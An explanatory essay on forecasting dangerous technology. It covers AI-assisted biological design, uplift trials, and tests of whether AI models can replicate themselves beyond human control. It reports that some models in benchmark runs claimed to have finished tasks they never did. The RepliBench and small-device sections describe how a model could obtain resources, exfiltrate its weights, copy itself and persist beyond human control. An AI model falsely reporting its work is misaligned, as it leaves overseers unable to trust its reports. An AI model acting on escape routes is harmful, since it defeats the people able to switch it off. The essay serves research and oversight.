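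Participants in the 2017 bioengineering scan considered xenobiology, the attempt to build living things with an unfamiliar chemistry, which can include mirror life. They left it off the final list as too improbable, too difficult or too far off. Wintle and colleagues acknowledged that such issues can make good subjects for a scan for exactly those reasons, and suggested a separate process for them. A panel that must choose 20 issues from 70 will tend to favour those it finds plausible, and a dangerous combination may look implausible while one of its parts is missing.

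### Scoring a warning that people heed

If nobody ever creates mirror bacteria, that alone won't show whether the warning prevented a catastrophe, the project would have proved too difficult, or the bacteria would have been less dangerous than the scientists feared.

Suppose a surveyor warns that ten village-hall roofs are likely to leak this winter, and the villages repair all ten. None leaks, so the surveyor's precision appears to be zero, whether all ten would have leaked or none. The villages could test the warning by repairing only five of the roofs, chosen at random, and checking whether the others leak. That might be acceptable for roofs, but nobody should test warnings of a possible catastrophe by letting half of the flagged projects go ahead.

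Even the early warning system for health technology has a mild form of this problem. Simpson and colleagues pointed out that such systems exist partly to help control how new technologies spread, so a warning may itself reduce a technology's impact.

Scans can also help their predictions come true. According to Wintle and colleagues, scans of Antarctic science led to roadmaps that countries have used to guide their investments. Funding the topics on a list makes them more likely to succeed, so the list looks more accurate than it was. A panel equally skilled at predicting promising and dangerous research could therefore score higher on the promising research.

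Reviewers can still examine a warning without waiting for the harm to occur. They can check its factual claims, ask independent specialists whether they reach the same conclusion, and find out whether researchers changed their plans because of it. In the mirror-life case, they could review the technical report and ask the scientists who gave up the goal of creating mirror life what they would otherwise have done. Their answers would be evidence that the warning had an effect, but the size of the danger would remain an estimate.

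## Could the path to AI-assisted biological design have been seen in the literature?

AI-assisted biological design means using AI to design molecules or organisms and to plan how to make and test them in the laboratory. Most people who do this want better medicines, enzymes or crops, but the same abilities could help someone cause serious harm. The field is a good test case because its parts developed largely in public and researchers have since tested how much some of them help people.

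The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, publishes horizon scans of "AIxBio", the overlap between AI and the life sciences. Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, describes three research threads that are joining:

- Large language models answer biological questions, and agents built on them use software to carry out tasks with many steps.
- Biological AI tools, which developers train on biological data, predict the shapes of proteins or propose new proteins and genomes.
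- Laboratory automation ranges from robots that handle liquids to "cloud labs" that run experiments for distant customers.

Suppose a company wants an enzyme that removes grass stains in cold water. A chemist could describe the enzyme in plain English to an AI agent, which would get candidate designs from a biological AI tool, have a robot test them, and use the results to improve the next batch. The agent, the design tool and the robot are each useful alone, but together they could do much of the work of a specialised team.

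As with ride-hailing, analysts could disagree about what the parts are. Teran also calls data a bottleneck for biological AI tools, so another analyst might reasonably count large-scale data collection as a fourth thread.

### When the threads met

Expert panels had noticed parts of this convergence years earlier. The 2017 bioengineering scan listed laboratories in which AI software designs experiments for robots to run, and its 2020 successor listed protein design with machine learning. Neither item was about language models, which surged as a topic at AI conferences only after 2022.

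By June 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) had linked language models to the misuse of biology. A forecast based on publication counts would therefore have had little time to give a warning before people were discussing the danger.

The public milestones for biological AI tools are fairly clear. AlphaFold 3, which models how proteins combine with other molecules, came out in 2024. An open-source competitor with comparable abilities followed six months later and took a quarter of the computing power to train. Teran also describes a project in which researchers used a genome model to generate 302 new versions of a virus that infects bacteria, 16 of which were viable. RFdiffusion3, released in December 2025, combined several kinds of protein design in one open-source program.

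Language models reached expert level on some written tests at about the same time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared them with people with biology PhDs. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first beat these experts on open-ended biology questions in early 2024 and on troubleshooting experiments in mid-2024.

Laboratory automation is the least advanced thread. In the spring 2026 update of *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, Teran (2026) reports that GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in a Ginkgo Bioworks cloud lab. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that require both biology and software skills, includes a smaller demonstration in which a language model wrote instructions for a routine procedure and a laboratory robot carried them out successfully. Leading agents also matched or beat human experts on the benchmark's computer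 tasks.

It is harder to say when anyone first wrote about all three threads together. The winter scan did so in March 2026, but it was probably not the first, so that is only the latest possible date. Official priorities changed later, when the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, added AI to its list of technology priorities in July 2026, according to the commission's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026).

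### What the scans predicted

For the winter scan, Teran reviewed published work and consulted 21 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations in late 2025, through interviews and other contact. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, a working group reviews each draft, and the organisers invite earlier participants back for later scans. This procedure is lighter than the one used for the bioengineering scans, which included rounds of private scoring.

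For the next 6 to 18 months, Teran predicted:

- much better integration between agents and biological software;
- more automated laboratories, with progress towards rooms that need no people;
- protein and genome models whose designs need less laboratory testing;
- "closed-loop" systems that design, test and refine molecules without waiting for a person to interpret the results.

Teran expected that language models would probably run biological workflows at or above the level of human experts within two to five years, but that they would remain limited because they struggle with cases very different from their training data.

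Some experts considered genome models revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. They also disagreed about whether the existing data was sufficient. Some thought it only needed a system capable of connecting it, while others thought biological data was too messy and incomplete for large advances. This second disagreement matters a lot for forecasting convergence, because if the data is too messy and incomplete, joining the three threads will achieve less than their separate progress suggests.

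In the spring update, Teran judged that the trajectory "continues largely as expected". Protein design and coding agents had improved, but laboratory automation had not brought the transformation some people anticipated. Cloud labs could automate particular workflows but not the variety of work a human researcher does. Some experts had also noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious.

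This is an informative progress report but weak evidence that the predictions were accurate. Teran wrote both scans, so the same person made and judged the predictions. The update's interviews and main findings run only to the beginning of April 2026, about six months after the first interviews and less than a month after NTI published the winter scan. Even the shortest forecast period had hardly begun. The predictions also have no probabilities, and phrases such as "significant improvements" can be interpreted in many ways. An outside reviewer could score them more usefully in 2027, but would first have to decide what counts as success.

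### Written tests and computer tasks

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known measure of how well language models answer practical questions about virology. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and failed experiments but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

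The experts could score that low and still know a lot of virology, because each question requires a test-taker to identify all the correct statements in a list of four to ten. A list of five has 32 possible combinations of true and false, so someone who knows most of the answer can still get the question wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

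The test shows that models have practical knowledge that many experts lack, but not whether a beginner could get that knowledge out of a model, recognise a wrong answer or use a right one. The Beam report similarly distinguishes risk-relevant knowledge from the ability to carry out a whole act of misuse.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well beginners could do biology tasks with a language model's help. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the people using them, so the participants were apparently not using the models as effectively as they could.

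UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment). The group with language models had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as "almost five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the other group did, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

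The protocol result is still impressive, but it measures how well models write protocols. UK AISI scored the protocols for feasibility on a ten-point scale and tested only selected ones in a laboratory. It also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This correlation is hard to interpret, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

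### The laboratory trial

The largest public trial of beginners in a laboratory had a less alarming result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the assessors didn't know which group had produced each result.

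Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with internet access but no language models (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of the language-model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that fell just short of significance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculate that, with success rates as low as those observed, the trial would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. The confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times it.

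The partial results showed signs of a modest benefit. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the language-model group than of the other group completed the step. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, they estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with a language model, but the plausible range again included no benefit. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect for beginners in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a small one.

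### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, and a person can choose the right answer or write a good protocol without being able to carry out the procedure. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, the people who used language models also became less convinced that the models were helping.

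In December 2025, before the trial's results came out, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they rely on hands-on skill as a barrier, because models can put much of the important knowledge into words.

A later analysis of the trial gives them some support. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on a step that required only a computer. Some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill had therefore started with the model's wrong advice. The 2026 models the researchers tested no longer made those mistakes. This suggests that a new trial could find a larger effect, but beginners might still struggle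 with the practical work even with better advice.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of beginners would not detect that. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project, so they tested separate skills. They tested mainly one thread, because their participants had language models but no laboratory automation, which might have made up for some of the missing manual skill.

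### The developers' thresholds

AI developers cannot wait for a perfect trial before releasing a model, so they set thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections that it called precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic technical education develop weapons. This is a much weaker claim than having shown that the model gives such help, and it is consistent with a trial that found no significant effect.

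Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher threshold if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 the company treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", according to its *System Card* (2026).

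The higher threshold is particularly hard to test. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, found that the decision was based mostly on evaluations run by people, in which models had failed to show good strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Such evaluations are slow and depend on the people involved. Anthropic has meanwhile continued to restrict access. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the general-use version of its November model has strong biology safeguards, and biomedical research organisations can apply to use Mythos, which uses the same underlying model.

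In April 2026, according to Teran's update, OpenAI and Anthropic put their newest models in equivalent risk tiers. Both companies expected the models to give meaningful help to users with some technical background, but not to match an expert's help in developing new weapons capable of catastrophe. These judgements are useful evidence of what the developers believe after extensive testing, but they do not measure how many people could succeed, because setting a threshold also involves deciding how much risk to accept.

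### How the experts' forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute provides an unusually clear comparison between forecasts and results. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them when AI would gain various abilities, including outperforming the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

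Most survey participants expected AI to match a group of top-performing virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. The typical forecast was therefore at least five years too late.

The participants also estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on the test. Experts apparently did not raise their estimates to 1.5% once AI had done so. After o3's result, the institute surveyed a different group of 77 forecasters, and their median was still 0.3%, although they used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. Once a model had passed the test, people may have decided that the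 test meant less than they had thought.

The second survey also asked for predictions of the trial by Hong and colleagues before its results were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts of the share of people who would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Language models and internet |
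|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. But only 17 virologists took part, so the comparison between groups is uncertain. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

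The two errors were in opposite directions, so no simple correction would have fixed both. Someone who learned from the first survey to expect faster progress would have forecast the trial less accurately.

### What only testing could show

The literature contained enough to make this convergence worth investigating. Publications described each line of research, panels had picked out pairs of them by 2020, and the possible misuse of language models in biology was in print by June 2023. None of this required an algorithm to find a hidden link. But the path seems clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. An analyst in 2020 would have had many other promising combinations to choose from, and this one did not stand out in the publication counts.

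Readers could not tell from publications how much the combination would help, or whom it would help. Even specialists who knew the literature well misjudged both the models' test scores and how useful they would be in a laboratory. Much of the relevant evidence also appeared outside journals. NTI notes that gains in capability often appear in model releases, product launches and benchmark results before peer-reviewed papers describe them, so a program that screens biology preprints would miss many of these gains.

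Testing adds a further delay. The 2023 paper's title asked whether language models could widen access to dual-use biotechnology. Results from the largest laboratory trial of that question came out in February 2026, and the trial used models from the previous summer. By November, Rodriguez and colleagues had found that newer models no longer made some of the mistakes that had held back the trial's participants.

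## Could the path to autonomous replication have been seen in the literature?

People recognized without text mining that an AI system might copy itself out of human control. The Asilomar AI Principles, which thousands of scientists and public figures endorsed in 2017, already called for strict controls on AI designed to replicate itself. Predicting when AI systems would be able to copy themselves this way was much harder. Researchers have mostly tried to find out by testing models, so the test results can be compared with what a count of papers could have revealed.

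### The four parts of RepliBench

In April 2025 UK AISI, which also tests models on biology, released a benchmark of the skills that autonomous replication would require. To choose the skills, its researchers adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work backwards from a failure, such as a power cut, to the events that must occur for it to happen. According to UK AISI's *RepliBench*, the announcement of the benchmark, an AI system would have to do four things:

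- **Obtain resources:** get the money or computing power to run new copies.
- **Obtain model weights:** extract its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the computers where its developer keeps them.
- **Replicate onto computers:** set up working copies of itself on new machines.
- **Persist there:** keep its access to those machines and avoid coming back under human control for long periods.

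The *RepliBench* paper describes 86 tasks in 20 families and gives results for five leading models. The announcement's text gives figures of 65 tasks and seven models, although one of its captions also gives 86 tasks. The researchers ran the tests in an isolated environment and, where possible, simulated outside services such as payment companies.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when the researchers used only the hardest versions. These scores are pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This measure is generous, because a model that solves a task on only 7% of its attempts has about an even chance of solving it at least once in ten. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can sometimes do a task, not that it can do it reliably.

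The models did well at tasks with clearly defined interfaces, such as using a cloud computing company's website. They could extract model weights protected by simple security, but struggled with more realistic defences, with identity checks like those banks use, and with setting up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

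Some of the low scores may understate what the models could do outside the test. UK AISI reports that models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation.

UK AISI's review of trends reports a large improvement in later models. On 11 of the 20 task families, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were strongest at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to replicate onto computers and persist there. The institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, and thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

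### What success at the parts implies

UK AISI draws a stronger conclusion from failure on the benchmark than from success. A model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own. But a model that can do them all might still be unable to replicate, because it would have to carry out the whole sequence in less forgiving conditions and without anyone noticing.

Suppose an AI agent has to organise a village concert by booking a hall, hiring a pianist, advertising the event and selling tickets, and it succeeds at each stage 80% of the time. If the stages are independent, all four go well in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41% of cases, so most of its concerts fail even though it is good at every stage.

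Retries can change this a lot. If the agent can try each stage twice, and the second try is independent of the first, it fails a stage only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and completes all four stages 85% of the time. Retries help less if the agent keeps making the same mistake, or if a failed attempt makes the next one harder, for example because a pianist gets annoyed and stops answering. Similarly, one clumsy attempt by an AI system to replicate might alert the people trying to stop it.

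The stages also may not be independent, because they all depend on the agent's general ability. An agent that misreads dates could get the hall, the pianist, the advertisements and the tickets wrong for the same concert. Its failures would then fall on fewer concerts, leaving more concerts with none. In the extreme case, the same 20% of concerts go wrong at every stage and the other 80% succeed, even without retries.

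General ability matters even more over time, because a better model can improve every stage at once. The table shows the chance that all four stages succeed, assuming again that stages and retries are independent.

| Success at each stage on one try | Whole concert, one try per stage | Whole concert, up to two tries per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 32% |
| 80% | 41% | 85% |
| 95% | 81% | 99% |

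If a task has four stages and allows one try at each, raising the success rate of each stage from 50% to 95% makes success at the whole task 13 times as likely. A capability with several stages can therefore seem far away while its parts improve steadily, and then arrive quickly.

All these figures assume that the list of stages is right. If the list omits a necessary stage, an agent could complete every listed stage and still fail to replicate. The list may also include a stage that an agent can bypass, which makes failure at a stage weaker evidence of safety. The research paper acknowledges that human assistance could make up for the areas in which models were weak. A different route might also avoid some of those areas. For example, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the model doesn't have to extract them from a guarded computer, and its failure at that task would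 be little reassurance.

### Tests of the whole chain

Researchers have since tested whether models can complete the sequence. In a study by the American organisation Palisade Research, reported in May 2026, AI models broke into computers that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, copied themselves and used the copies to attack other machines (Euronews, 2026). Success rates had risen sharply over the previous year as models got better at coding and at carrying out tasks on their own, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Anthropic's Claude Opus models succeeded more than 80% of the time in some scenarios.

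On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study of whether much smaller models could do something similar on cheap internet-connected devices. Zhou and Freeman write that such models may be only months away from being capable enough. Large models need data centres, where their developers can switch them off, but a small model spread across household devices would have no central off switch.

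In the hardware part of the study, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware that the researchers tried. The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). It ran at 0.39 tokens per second, or one word every three or four seconds. This shows that the devices can run such a model, but not that the model could get onto them by itself.

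For the replication test, the researchers built a closed network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. A model had to spread from one machine to the others and set up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, its true success rate under these conditions could plausibly be from about 30% to nearly 100%.

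Zhou and Freeman report that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. UK AISI had warned about this gap between doing the steps and completing the whole task. Zhou and Freeman estimate that, if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. Unlike most predictions in horizon scans, this one has a date and a fairly clear standard for success.

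The test was much easier than the real task would be. The imitation devices required no login, and they were too small to run the model directing the process, so it ran on a separate server. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the researchers regard the result as an upper limit on real-world success because of the missing login.

Critics thought the simplifications undermined the warning. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He pointed out that the researchers' software had launched the AI programs and that the programs had explicit instructions to spread. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a journalist at The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and called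 the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer is right that the study did not show a model replicating on ordinary devices without help. The directing model never moved to the devices it was supposed to be spreading across, which is a large omission. The objection about instructions seems weaker, because a test of ability has to tell the model what to do. Whether a model would do it unprompted is a separate question, and a person could deliberately give a model those instructions.

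We can also learn more from failures on an easy test than from successes. If small models can't complete the chain when no login is required, they are unlikely to complete it when one is. GLM-5.2 succeeded, but that doesn't show how it would do against real security.

Even a working replicator might be limited. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each copy would probably take a day or more. A network the size of Kimwolf, which comprises over two million hijacked devices, would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end AI chips. The model would also have to send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, which internet providers could detect. These limits suggest a slow spread, but they would be less reassuring if nobody were looking for it.

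### What paper counts could have added

An analyst counting papers would have noticed the surge in work on language models after 2022, but could not have told from the counts whether a model could set up a copy of itself on another computer. The counts could have looked much the same if models had only become good at summarising documents and writing emails.

The timing would not have helped much either. UK AISI's results cover models from early 2023 onwards, when the surge in papers was only beginning. A paper on "autonomous replication and adaptation", cited by Zhou and Freeman, was out by December 2023. A forecast based on growth in papers would have had to pick out this use of language models before people were writing about it.

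A search for merging fields, like Augur's, would face a different problem. Ride-hailing drew on four separate research threads, which an analyst could at least try to follow as they came together. RepliBench's four domains are harder to separate into threads, because a general-purpose model can use websites, write programs and manage computers, and it tends to get better at all of these together.

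The test results fit this explanation. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. Their scores on the replication tasks rose over much the same period. This doesn't prove that both improvements had the same cause, but developers had built these general-purpose models for other work, and Palisade also found that success at replication rose with general skill at coding and autonomous tasks.

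UK AISI attributes progress in AI mainly to better algorithms, more and better data, and more computing power. Agents have accelerated it further, aided by software that lets a model use tools and divide a job into steps. In late 2024, the best such software raised success on a well-known software engineering test by almost 40% over the same kind of model with minimal support. Researchers publish on all these subjects, but the number of papers is a poor measure of how much the resulting systems improve.

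As in biology, much of the improvement reached the public through products. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes how gains in Anthropic's chatbot led to gains in coding agents and then in autonomous agents. Someone with access to a new model could test it without waiting for a paper, which might never appear if a company kept the work private. The tests might even cause a rise in publications about replication, since a striking result gives other researchers something to write about.

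Direct testing could also detect a change in the rate of progress. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. That raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. Publication counts probably could not have revealed this acceleration so quickly, or distinguished these models from their predecessors.

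Some parts of the capability did depend on more distinct lines of research. The models in the original RepliBench study all struggled with the identity check, which involved producing convincing images. UK AISI expected scores on it to improve substantially because better image generators had come out after the tests. In this small example of anticipating convergence, the researchers recognised that progress in one area could supply a part that was missing in another. They already had a list of the parts and knew which were missing, so they only needed to notice what new models could do.

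Research on running AI models on small devices might have provided another clue. It has many harmless uses, such as a phone assistant that works offline. An analyst following it could have questioned the assumption that capable models would stay in data centres, but only by reading the papers with replication in mind. Counting them would at most have shown that the subject was popular. Zhou and Freeman still had to run the experiments to find out which models could complete the chain.

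So paper counts would probably have added very little to direct testing in this case. Reading the literature was more useful because it helped people decide what to test. UK AISI's researchers built on earlier studies that had tested particular skills, such as copying weights between machines. Even the forecast that small models would catch up by the end of 2026 was based on models' past performance rather than publication trends.

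Testing gives less warning than a successful forecast would, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. Someone must also have thought of the capability to test for it. People had thought of autonomous replication at least eight years before RepliBench, so there was little left for a method of finding unsuspected combinations to discover. A dangerous combination that nobody had imagined would have no benchmark, and good results on existing tests would give no information about it.

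## What do publication records miss?

Publication-based methods, however good, can detect only published research that a database has indexed and a search returns as relevant.

### Work that stays inside companies

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. Publication counts would not have revealed these weaknesses, which are unrelated to the papers Anthropic had recently published on another branch of cryptography, though readers of those papers could have learned that its models were good at this kind of work.

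The companies had good reason to keep the weaknesses secret, because publishing them could help attackers before defenders had time to act. Other research stays private for commercial reasons. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) summarises a news report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher there said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", referring to the Google work that underlies today's language models. A six-month delay may not matter much to someone forecasting three years ahead, but it is longer than UK AISI's estimated doubling time for cybersecurity tasks.

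Large companies still publish a lot of AI research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, a 2025 count of papers on large general-purpose AI models, found that Google and Microsoft had produced more of them than any other institution, and that companies as a whole accounted for about 22%. The head of an AI company, quoted in The Next Web (2025), therefore seems to overstate the case in saying that DeepMind's decision ended an era of openness. But a company can publish hundreds of papers while holding back the few that matter most, and a count can't show whether it has done so.

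*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the presence of industry-funded papers at AI venues is declining and suggests that companies may be moving to their own channels.

Start-ups publish much less. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies scientific practice, and his colleagues examined 317 private AI companies that had been valued at more than $1 billion. According to a *Science* news story reproduced by Roughly Daily, more than half had never led a paper or preprint. Together, the 317 companies accounted for about one in 1,000 AI papers in 2025. OpenAI employed roughly 4,500 people, but only eight had written five or more of the papers the study counted. These figures understate what the companies disclose, because the study left out blog posts, technical reports and released code.

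The unpublished work may also include the most capable systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and that employees were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If the companies did keep future models internal, outsiders could not read about them or test them.

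Biology is moving in a similar direction. In the spring 2026 scan, Teran reports that companies are using closed biological data sets to gain a competitive advantage, which could make it harder for outsiders to see what the resulting models can do. AI companies are also concentrating the advanced capabilities of their newest life-science products in managed-access programs. This is one expert's assessment, and the scan does not measure how much has become less visible.

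Even safety research may stay private. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former employees who say companies leave some of it unpublished or hold it back for a long time, but describes the evidence as limited and anecdotal. Concern about misuse and lack of time could explain some of these cases. The developers of ETO's *Map of Science* acknowledge in its documentation that they have no way of knowing how much unpublished research exists.

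### Delay

Published research also takes time to reach an analyst. ETO advises caution with the Map's data on the last one to two years because its sources are slow to add new papers and their details. The Map's growth forecasts require at least 20 papers from the previous 12 months.

Suppose researchers first keep bees in heated greenhouses in 2027. The first paper appears in 2028, the topic reaches 20 papers a year in 2030, and the database has most of those papers by 2031. A growth forecast made in 2031 could be right, but it would come four years after the first experiment.

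Preprints can shorten the wait for the first paper, but they don't make a topic reach 20 papers any sooner. A keyword search will detect the topic even later if the first few groups call it "winter pollination", "indoor apiculture" and "heated hives", because their papers will look like three tiny topics until researchers settle on a name.

### Studies of outdated models

A recent paper can also contain old information. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a large database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. They used a language model to pick out 18,574 such papers. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the best model tested with the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

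For this comparison they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates from 41 benchmarks. An average score would not work well, because models take different tests and old tests become too easy. The index instead uses a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who took different exams. If Ana beats Ben on one exam and Ben beats Cara on another, Ben's results connect the two, and Ana is probably stronger than Cara. The basic formula is:

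expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the known scores.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a version of GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

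The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available, and this gap was widening by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points below Claude Opus 4.5. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could process gave a test date. For the others, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap fell to 3.83 points when they assumed a year and rose to 14.84 when they assumed no delay. It was only 3.52 among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, but those papers may have been prepared more carefully than most, so the gap may be different for the rest.

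The audit compares papers only with public models. If Mills's sources are right, academic studies are even further behind the models inside the companies.

A result from an old model can still be correct, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not check whether newer models would have changed any conclusions. But they estimate that 52.5% of abstracts contained conclusions about AI in general, not just the models tested. Someone who mines abstracts for statements about what AI can't do may therefore collect limitations that newer models no longer have.

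In a separate analysis described by Gringras and Salahshoor, Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined 11,628 records on language models in medicine. They measured the time between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication, and found that this gap was growing too. Their result is not a replication because they used a different measure, but it makes the trend more believable.

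### Vocabulary, languages and things that are not papers

Keyword searches can miss many papers, even on a subject with well-known names. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" and "Claude", then checked a sample of 9,379 papers from two related subject areas that the search had not found. Of these, 336 were relevant, which implies that the search missed about 4,760 papers in the full pool. It had found 7,138 from the same subject areas and years, so it found about 60% of the relevant papers.

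This is one of the more useful figures in the literature, because most searches have no estimate of recall. It probably overstates the recall of a search for convergence, since language models have brand names that authors tend to mention, whereas a new combination of research threads may have no agreed name.

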